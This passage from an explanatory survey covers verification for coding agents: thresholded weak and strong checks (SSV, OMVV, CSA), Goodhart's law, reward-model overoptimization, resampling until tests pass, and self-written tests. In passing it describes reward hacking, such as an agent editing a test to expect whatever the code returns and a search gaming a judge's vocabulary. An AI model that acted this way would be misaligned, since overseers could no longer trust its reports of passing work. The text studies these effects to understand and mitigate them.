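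Calibration matters too, because the thresholds apply to probabilities. If the agent took a green result in the middle row to mean a 95% chance that the patch was correct when the true chance was 75%, it would accept every green patch. It would expect an average loss of 0.4 per patch, but the actual average would be 2.

### How Selective Strong Verification learns its thresholds

Real scores may be badly calibrated, and the relation between score and correctness can change as new kinds of task arrive. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets a target for each error rate, and SSV adjusts the two thresholds as verdicts come in.

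SSV moves the accept threshold only when a verdict shows that a response was wrong. It raises the threshold if the response had scored above it, and lowers the threshold slightly otherwise. With a target of 10%, the upward step is nine times as large as the downward one, so the steps cancel out when one in ten wrong responses scores above the threshold. The rule for the reject threshold mirrors this one. SSV moves that threshold only when a verdict shows that a response was correct, lowering it if the response had scored below it and raising it slightly otherwise.

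SSV always requests an outside verdict in the middle zone. It also requests one for a small random share of the responses it would otherwise accept or reject on the score alone. Without these spot checks, it would never detect a false accept. It could discover wrong responses only if they scored at or below the accept threshold, and each of these would lower that threshold. The accept threshold would fall towards the reject threshold, and SSV would accept more and more wrong responses.

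Each spot check also represents similar cases that SSV did not check, so if SSV checks 10% of its confident cases, it makes the resulting adjustments ten times as large. With a basic step of 0.01 and a 10% target, a wrong response found by a spot check in the accept zone raises the threshold by 0.09, while one found in the middle zone lowers it by 0.001.

Kiyani and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any sequence of tasks and any weak verifier, however poor:

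false-accept rate ≤ target + (1 + 2η/q) ÷ (ηN) + √(2L ÷ (qN)) + L ÷ (3qN)

N is the number of wrong responses so far, η is the basic step size and q is the lowest spot-check probability. L is the natural logarithm of 4/δ, where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The same bound holds for the false-reject rate, with N counting correct responses. More frequent spot checks tighten the bound but raise the asking rate.

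The bound tightens slowly as wrong responses accumulate. With spot checks on 10% of confident cases, a step size of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is still 35 percentage points above the target after a thousand wrong responses, and 3 points above after a hundred thousand. It therefore gives no meaningful guarantee for a coding agent that makes a few dozen mistakes on a project.

### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

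Measured error rates can be much closer to the target than the bound requires. Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on MATH, a set of competition-style problems at five difficulty levels, and on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed the answers and DeepSeek-Chat scored them; both models date from 2024. On MATH, the strong verifier was GPT-4o, which compared each answer with the reference answer. On Sudoku, where the model proposed one digit at a time, it was a program that compared each digit with the puzzle's only solution. With both targets at 5%, the final false-accept rates on MATH were between 4.7% and 5.3%, and the false-reject rates were between 4.3% and 4.7%. The step sizes varied with difficulty and target, though, and a developer would have to find suitable ones for a new kind of task.

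During the Sudoku runs with 10% targets, the accept threshold fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and the reject threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.24. The range between them, where SSV always requested an outside verdict, therefore shrank by almost a third. With 5% targets, the accept threshold rose from 0.95 to 0.988.

The next table shows how accuracy on Sudoku changed with the number of strong checks. The weak-only method used no strong checks and chose the candidate digit with the highest score.

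| Method | Target for both errors | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | – | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV | 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV | 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV | 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV | 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak score only | – | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks and solved about one fewer puzzle per hundred. Even with 5% targets, it kept four-fifths of the improvement gained by always using the strong check instead of the weak score alone.

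On the hardest MATH problems (level 5), SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while always asking for a strong check reached 63.5% with 2.8. The saving was smaller than on easier problems because the weak check's scores were less informative. A correct answer outscored a wrong one in about 88% of random pairs at level 2, but in only about 74% at level 5. The scores' average distance from 0.5 also fell, from 0.467 to 0.358. GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of level 2 problems correctly and 48% of level 5 problems, so the weak check was less informative where mistakes were more common.

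### Several weak verifiers

A developer may have several cheap checks to choose from, and the best one can depend on the task. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend SSV to a pool of weak verifiers. Their algorithm, OMVV, picks one verifier at random for each response, with probabilities that depend on past performance. The loss for a verifier combines its cost with the squared distance between its score and the strong verdict. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, since a score of 0.9 may mean different things from different verifiers. They prove that the expected excess loss over the best single verifier grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero.

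The test of OMVV used two small language models as weak verifiers, one costing 0.1 times as much as a strong check and the other 0.2 times. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers to each of 400 MATH problems, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest. Both error targets were 20%.

| Method | Accuracy | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Average cost per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
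| SSV with the cheaper verifier | 67.75% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.371 |
| SSV with the dearer verifier | 69.75% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.343 |
| OMVV with both | 73.25% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.308 |

SSV missed its false-accept target by a wide margin here and also missed it on the other three datasets in the main experiment. The two small models gave wrong MATH answers an average score of about 0.83. SSV's bound allows large errors in a run of at most 2,000 responses, so these misses don't contradict the proof. But they show that SSV's good results in the original experiments may not carry over to a short run with a poor verifier.

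OMVV chose the cheaper verifier with a probability of 0.551 on easy problems and 0.190 on hard ones. But it also had access to how many of the other candidate answers agreed with the one under review, which the SSV runs did not. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to a combination of routing, better scores and selective asking. A further test suggests that routing was not the main cause. When easy and hard problems alternated one by one, past performance was hardly any help in predicting which verifier suited the next problem, yet OMVV still reached 72.5% accuracy, against 68.75% for the better of the two SSV runs.

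### Verdicts on a random fraction of cases

The false-accept rate is a share of the wrong responses, not of the accepted ones, so a low rate can still leave many faults in the accepted work. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead limit the share of released answers that fail a verifier. Their example is a hospital whose contract caps that share at 5%. They argue that the limit must hold at all times, because a good long-run average cannot undo an early cluster of failures.

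The CSA system releases an answer when the model's confidence passes a threshold. It keeps a running tally of evidence for each of 15 thresholds and certifies a threshold when there is strong evidence that answers released at that level fail less often than the limit allows. CSA uses the most permissive certified threshold and releases nothing until it has certified one.

The standard version runs the verifier on every answer, including those it withholds. Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee still holds when the verifier checks only a random fraction of answers, though certification takes longer. The bound on the expected wait is inversely proportional to that fraction, so checking a tenth of the answers makes the bound ten times as large. They tested this on MATH problems with a limit of 40%, using 20 runs of 2,000 rounds for each setting.

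| Answers checked | Verifier calls | Average round of first certification | Answers released | Final failure rate among released answers | Runs that crossed the limit at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 70 | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 138 | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 405 | 312 | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 199 | 705 | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

In every row, CSA needed roughly 60 to 70 verdicts before the first certification, when it could begin relying on the model's confidence. Spreading verdicts over more work reduces the checking per answer but not this initial number. The rise in runs that crossed the limit is consistent with the proof, which allows a margin above the limit that shrinks as CSA releases more answers. An operator with a strict contract would still count those crossings as breaches.

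### Checks at intervals in a long task

Some tasks consist of many dependent steps, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often to pay for a perfect check in such a task when no weak score is available. The agent checks its work after every k steps and, if the check fails, redoes the whole segment. Frequent checks cost more, but infrequent ones mean that a single error wastes more work. For n steps, each with an error probability of ε, and a check that costs as much as c steps, the expected cost is

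(n ÷ k) × (k + c) ÷ (1 − ε)ᵏ

When checks are cheap and errors are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly √(c ÷ ε), where c is the cost of a check and ε is the error rate. If a check costs four times as much, the agent should therefore check about half as often.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. A program supplied the perfect check, and they counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. For these three values, the exact formula gives ideal intervals between checks of about 4, 7 and 12 steps. Among the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps required the least total work, as the formula for total work had predicted. Error rates differed sharply between points in the chain, although the formula assumes a constant rate.

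### Limits for coding agents

Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that SSV decides by the score alone, so its guarantees hold only on average over all rounds. A 10% false-accept rate over 1,000 wrong patches could mean that SSV accepted 20 of the 900 with ordinary bugs and 80 of the 100 with empty-list bugs, where the tests contain the same mistake as the code. The overall rate would look acceptable even though SSV accepted most of the patches with empty-list bugs.

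All the error guarantees also assume that the strong verdict is correct. Khosravi and Huo tested this assumption by flipping 20% of verdicts at random in a simulation. CSA stayed below its limit but released 35.0% of the answers, down from 59.8%. Random flips are mild compared with systematic errors, though. If hidden tests never include an empty list, they pass every patch that fails only on empty lists, and spot checks with those tests would never find the fault.

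In the SSV, OMVV and CSA experiments, a separate program decided when to ask for an outside verdict, so the model that wrote the answers did not weigh the score against the cost of asking. In SSV and OMVV, the model did not produce the verifier's score either. The results therefore indicate what a developer can build around an agent, but not how well an agent would make the same decision itself.

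Many coding agents get a verdict only after they hand over their work, so they cannot ask first. They then have one threshold instead of two, the score at which accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. With the losses of 8 and 4 from the earlier example, that score is 0.67. An agent whose patch has a 75% chance of being correct should ask for a review if possible and otherwise hand the patch over.

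## Why a proxy predicts less as search against it goes on

The rules for accepting a patch or asking for a review rely on a learned link between the score and correctness. Searching for a higher score can weaken that link. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring of fifty patches favours anything that raises the score, including errors in the score. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How far it applies depends on the kind of error in the score and on the *search pressure*, which is how strongly the candidates have been selected or trained to score well.

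### Noise, unfamiliar territory and interference

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, is selection on noise. For example, if fifty models are scored on a validation set, the top score is probably partly due to luck. This happens with any inexact measure, however carefully designed.

In extremal Goodhart, the search goes outside the range where anyone has observed the link between proxy and target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so its readings no longer track damage in the strongest winds. A coding agent might learn from ordinary patches that shorter ones contain fewer faults, then search for the shortest patch and find one that deletes the failing feature.

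Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what causes it. A teacher who changes students' grades has not taught them anything, and an agent that edits a test to expect whatever the code already returns makes the test pass without fixing the fault. Manheim and Garrabrant add an adversarial variant, in which another party with different goals exploits the measure, as in deliberate test gaming.

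*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes selection on noise as the easiest kind to deal with, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a lucky score. It compares the extremal kind to extrapolation, where behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range and is hard to predict from data inside it.

### Selection on noise, step by step

Suppose each candidate has a target score T and a proxy score P = T + E, where E is an error unrelated to T. Both T and E follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

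1. The variance of P is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with T is 1. The correlation between them is therefore 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71.
2. The target splits into two parts, T = P/2 + R, where R = (T − E)/2. R has a variance of 0.5 and is independent of P, so selecting on the proxy doesn't affect it.
3. The top 1% of candidates by proxy all score above 3.29. Their proxy scores are close together, with a variance v of only 0.19 instead of 2.
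4. Within this group, the covariance of T and P is v/2 and the variance of T is v/4 + 0.5. The correlation simplifies to √(v ÷ (v + 2)), or about 0.30.

The correlation falls because selection removes most of the variation in the proxy but leaves all of R. The next table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs. Its last column gives the average target score the agent would get if it could select by the target itself.

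| Candidates kept | Correlation of proxy and target | Average proxy | Average target | Average target if selected by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The average target rises in every row, so searching harder still helps. But the *selection gap*, the true score lost by choosing by the proxy instead of the target, also grows, from 0.51 for the top 10% to 0.99 for the top 0.1%. The proxy also overstates the quality of the selected candidates by a factor of two. An agent that knows this can halve the scores, which corrects its expectations but doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

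A high overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy ranks finalists. Even a correlation of 0.9 among all candidates falls to 0.54 among the top 1%. Conversely, a researcher who measures a correlation of 0.30 among the survivors of a long search might conclude that the proxy was never much good, even though the search relied mostly on it to find them.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates tends to zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Their results for other kinds of error are less reassuring.

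### Heavy-tailed errors

When a proxy score is the sum of a normally distributed target value and a normally distributed error, a very high score most likely means that both are fairly high. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for the target as well as the error. If the error is instead *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error and an ordinary target value.

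In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an agent that accepts only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a steadily rising threshold. They assume the proxy's error is independent of the target. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target score of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, so the search achieves nothing. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target score of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

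A bug in the scoring code can have much the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose that in the normal example, one candidate in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its proxy score. These candidates make up about a tenth of the top 1% by proxy, which lowers the average target there only slightly, from 1.88 to 1.72. They make up nearly all of the top 0.1%, where the average target is close to 0, about what picking at random would give.

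El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further selection on the proxy is useless, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. An exponentially distributed error with a bounded target gives the weak version. Once the cut-off is above the highest possible target score, raising it further doesn't change the distribution of target scores among the accepted candidates, and the correlation between proxy and target among them is exactly zero. An error with a power-law distribution, which has a much thicker tail, can make the correlation among the top candidates negative. They suggest that selecting the top 1% safely in that case requires an overall correlation of about 0.99995. If the error depends on the target, so that the worst candidates have the thickest error tails, harder selection can drive the average target score down without limit.

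To find out whether real scores have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which are trained to score a language model's answers as human raters would. They analysed the scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one on random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for sequences with extreme scores found only small gains. This suggests that the two models' errors are light-tailed. However, their more favourable result requires errors to be independent of the target, which Kwa and colleagues note is probably not true in practice.

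They also examined a common safeguard used when training a language model on a reward model's scores. Developers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the *KL divergence* between the new and old distributions of outputs. This penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can behave as before almost all the time and very rarely produce an output whose score is far too high. This raises its average score a great deal with very little divergence and no improvement in quality.

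### The proxy and gold reward-model experiments

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings to trace a whole curve would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. They used this model to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

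They then searched against the proxy in two ways. Under best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Under reinforcement learning, repeated updates change the language model itself to raise the proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed two curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

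The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, the α term gives the initial improvement and the β term eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

Distance grows slowly with the number of samples, since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give d = 1.18, a thousand give 2.43 and 60,000 give 3.16. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 with about 150 samples and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction in an experiment with up to 60,000, so it is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

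The normal example helps explain the two terms, because with independent normal errors the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, only more slowly. So selection on noise can explain part of a shortfall but not a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length long after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

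A penalty on KL divergence limited the damage no more than stopping early would have. It raised the proxy score that the model could reach at a given distance, but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues also calculated how the gold score would change if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the proxy k times during the search. If the coefficients stayed constant and the distances added up, the final gold score under reinforcement learning would be higher by βd log k. Fresh labels would offset the β term but not the loss from noise. For an agent, the equivalent of fresh labels would be outside verdicts on its latest candidates.

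The experiments used GPT-3-era models on a single kind of task, and a reward model stood in for human judgements, so the results don't capture errors in those judgements. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

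### Where the errors lie

Not every proxy produces the rise and fall seen in those experiments, though it is sometimes assumed that all do. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simple counterexample of a proxy that equals the target plus a constant. Best-of-n sampling with this proxy still picks the best candidate however many there are, so the offset is as harmless here as in multi-fidelity search.

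The effect of more search depends on the quality of the candidates at each level of the proxy ranking. As n grows, best-of-n draws its winner from an ever narrower band at the top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible results: more search can help throughout, help and then harm, harm and then help, or harm from the start. The table gives an invented example of each, with a fifth pattern in the last row. Each candidate is either correct or wrong, and the first column gives the percentiles of the proxy ranking where the correct ones lie.

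| Where the correct candidates lie | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50th to 98th | 48% | 82% | 13% | 0% |
| Below the 50th and above the 99th | 51% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Below the 50th | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30th to 60th and 99th to 99.9th | 31% | 9% | 54% | 37% |

In the second row, the proxy is wrong about only the top 2% of candidates. This error is enough to ruin a search with a thousand samples, but a test on randomly chosen candidates would probably miss it.

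In the last row, the share of correct winners falls, rises and falls again as n grows. This contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the true score can change direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. An agent that has seen its true score peak and decline therefore can't be sure that further search will keep lowering it, though it would need evidence to expect a recovery.

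Their remedy, HedgeTune, uses a calibration set of candidates with both proxy and true scores to estimate the best n. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, gave an average true score about 10% higher than always taking the top one. In another experiment, they trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger one. Some of the proxies' scores conflicted with the larger model's so consistently that the best policy was to ignore them. HedgeTune needs true scores for its calibration set, so a developer has to obtain outside verdicts before the search can use it.

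A search can also exploit a proxy without making the work worse. Wahi reports a case in which an automatic search over prompts raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the system's defect reports had not changed.

### What a known correlation guarantees

A developer may know how well a proxy correlates with the true reward in ordinary use but not where the proxy is wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan based a definition of reward hacking on that situation, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) summarises and extends it. The definition uses a reference policy, which is a way of behaving that the developer has already observed. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward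 over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the new policy departs from the reference policy. It trusts one particular proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every true reward that would be consistent with the known correlation, and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. With proxy and true reward both scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy's average under the reference policy set to 0, they prove that

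improvement in true reward ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the new policy's average proxy score. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. If an agent keeps only the top fraction s of its candidates, χ² equals 1/s − 1.

The bound can be applied to the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.71 and the proxy followed a normal distribution.

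| Candidates kept | Guaranteed change in average target | Change with independent normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Top 10% | −0.48 | +1.24 |
| Top 1% | −4.89 | +1.88 |

With a correlation of 0.71, mild selection is guaranteed to bring some improvement, but strong selection can cause a severe loss. Selecting the top 1% is guaranteed to bring improvement only if the correlation exceeds about 0.96. The difference between the last two columns shows how much it helps to know more about the errors than their overall size.

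The worst case is deliberately pessimistic, and few real errors will be as harmful. But the bound doesn't apply to a policy that does things the reference policy never did, because no observed correlation covers them. Liu and colleagues found that their method had better worst-case returns in five simulated environments than the penalty method it builds on.

### The ceiling on trying again until a test passes

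Coding agents often search in a simpler way, by writing new solutions until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this has a ceiling which no amount of computing can raise. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and f the chance that a wrong one passes. If correct solutions always pass, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

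- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p) × f.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − f), and the agent tries again.

Only the first two end the search. With unlimited attempts, the share of final solutions that are correct is therefore

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 81%. The agent reaches 73% within five attempts and 80% within ten. Halving f to 0.05 would raise the ceiling to 90%. However long it keeps trying with the original tests, the agent will not match a stronger model that gets 85% right at the first attempt.

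The ceiling is the probability, from Bayes' rule, that a solution is correct given a green result. More attempts make a green result more likely, but they don't raise the probability that a green solution is correct. Stroebl and colleagues consider false reds less of a problem because the agent can always try again, but each extra attempt is another chance of a false green. If correct solutions passed only 80% of the time, the ceiling in the example would fall from 81% to 77%.

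The formula applies to one task at a time, so putting an average success rate into it can be misleading. Stroebl and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, by dividing the tasks into easy ones (58%), where 87% of solutions were correct, and hard ones (42%), where 13% were. A wrong solution passed a quarter of the time. The overall success rate of 56% gives a ceiling of 84%. Calculating the ceiling for each group gives 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, or 72% on average.

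A red result is also evidence that the task is hard. With the same figures, a green result on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. After one red result, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and a green result on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%. If handing over a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two red results, even if computing is free.

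Their measurements on real solutions are consistent with this. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, to accept solutions, and much larger test suites to decide which were correct. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, are now old. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and even with unlimited retries, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When accepting a wrong solution was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested this way.

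Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. The formula predicts part of the trend without that explanation, because weaker models write more wrong solutions. The problem was also concentrated in tasks with poor tests. In one false green, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

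The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, with the same p and f each time. An agent that revises its code after reading the failed test's output may raise p, but it may also raise f by fitting the code to the test. People wrote the tests in these experiments. If an agent writes its own tests and bases them on the same misreading of the task as its code, as in the shop example, every patch with the resulting fault passes. For such faults f is 1, the ceiling is p, and trying again until the tests pass adds nothing.

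## Experiments on tests the agent writes itself

In self-debugging, a language model runs a program it has written, reads the result and revises the code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) examined self-debugging when the model also has to write the tests. The models it tested are now far behind the best ones, but the experiment separates two kinds of feedback that agents still use.

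### Feedback from outputs and from intermediate states

Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the same problem description. In *post-execution* self-debugging, the computer compares the program's output with the test's expected output. After a failure, the model receives either just a label marking the program as wrong or the test's input, expected output and actual output. In *in-execution* self-debugging, the model sees the values of the program's variables before and after each short block of code, for a given test input. It sees neither the expected output nor whether the test passed, so it has to judge from these values whether the program solves the problem.

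The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They worked on HumanEval, MBPP and 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds of debugging. A problem counted as solved if the code passed an extended set of hidden tests.

| Model | First attempt | Correct tests, details | Own tests, label | Own tests, details | Own inputs, trace |
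|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

Every model improved with tests known to be correct and got worse with its own tests and a comparison of outputs. Each of the 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so the smallest differences mean little, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16 fewer problems when it debugged using the details of its own tests.

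The models were better at choosing test inputs than at working out the expected outputs. Across HumanEval and MBPP, 91% to 98% of their test inputs were valid, but 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct. The share of suites in which every expected output was correct ranged from 44% to 59%. Mistakes clustered in particular problems. If they had been spread at random, about a third of GPT-4o's ten-test suites on HumanEval would have been fully correct, but 59% were.

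A single wrong expected output is enough to make a correct program fail its tests. About 41% of the test suites GPT-4o wrote for HumanEval contained one, and about 88% of its first programs were correct. If the two were independent, about 36% of all programs would be correct but fail because of a bad test, while only 12% were actually wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues did find that most programs that failed self-written tests on HumanEval and MBPP were correct. On LiveCodeBench, where first attempts were wrong far more often, a failure was more likely to indicate a real error. Label feedback raised GPT-4o's score there from 46.0% to 49.1%, but none of the other three models gained overall.

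The pass/fail label alone often worked better than detailed feedback because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong answer to aim for. A model that knows only that something failed can reread the problem and leave correct code alone. When the tests were correct, details worked better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 94.5% with details, compared with 92.7% with labels. Detailed feedback is therefore more useful than a label only if the test is reliable enough.

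The trace avoids this problem because it uses the test's input but not its expected output. It raised all four models' scores on LiveCodeBench, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Without an expected output, the model has to judge the trace itself, and if it has misunderstood the coding task, it can misjudge the trace too.

### Writing more or fewer test files

An agent in a real codebase has other ways to check its work, so writing tests there could have quite a different effect. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened SWE-bench tasks. The agents worked through a single command-line tool. Their instructions recommended testing edge cases, but the agents could decide whether and how to do so.

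The first 3,000 runs used these standard instructions. The last column of the table compares assertions, which raise an error unless a condition holds, with statements that print a value from the running program.

| Model | Issues solved | Tasks with new test files | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – |
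| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still solved more issues than three models that nearly always did. This comparison can't show whether test files help, because the models differ in many other ways. Within each model, the share of tasks with test files differed much less between solved and unsolved issues than it did between GPT-5.2 and those three models.

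The many printed values suggest that agents use test files largely to see what the program does. A file that only prints values fails only if something crashes, so passing is weak evidence that the program is correct. Like the trace in self-debugging, the printed values give the agent information without requiring it to specify an expected answer. More than half of the assertions that agents did write checked for an exact value, which is the kind of expectation the models in the 2025 experiment often got wrong.

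In the other 2,000 runs, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the instructions to tell two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. They then compared each model with its earlier runs on the same tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which the agent switched as asked | Issues solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Change in input tokens |
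|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant. The costs moved much more: Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no test files. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the bill.)

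GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but with the new instructions it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The test files may not have caused these swaps, because an agent's results vary between runs and each condition had only one run per task. With 54 outcomes changing, chance alone could easily move the total by a dozen issues in either direction, so the experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval even includes a loss of 32 issues out of 500, which most developers would think outweighs the saving.

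The count of test files also misses much of the testing that agents do, because it covers only new Python files with conventional test names. An agent can also run the project's existing tests or check something with a one-line command. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks, but it may have tested its work on more, and the agents told to write no test files could still run existing ones. That instruction also replaced the advice to test edge cases, and some of the paired runs used different versions of the agent software. The results cast doubt on whether an extra test file usually changes the outcome for these six models, all from late 2025, but they don't show how an agent would do if it could not test at all.

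### Mutation testing

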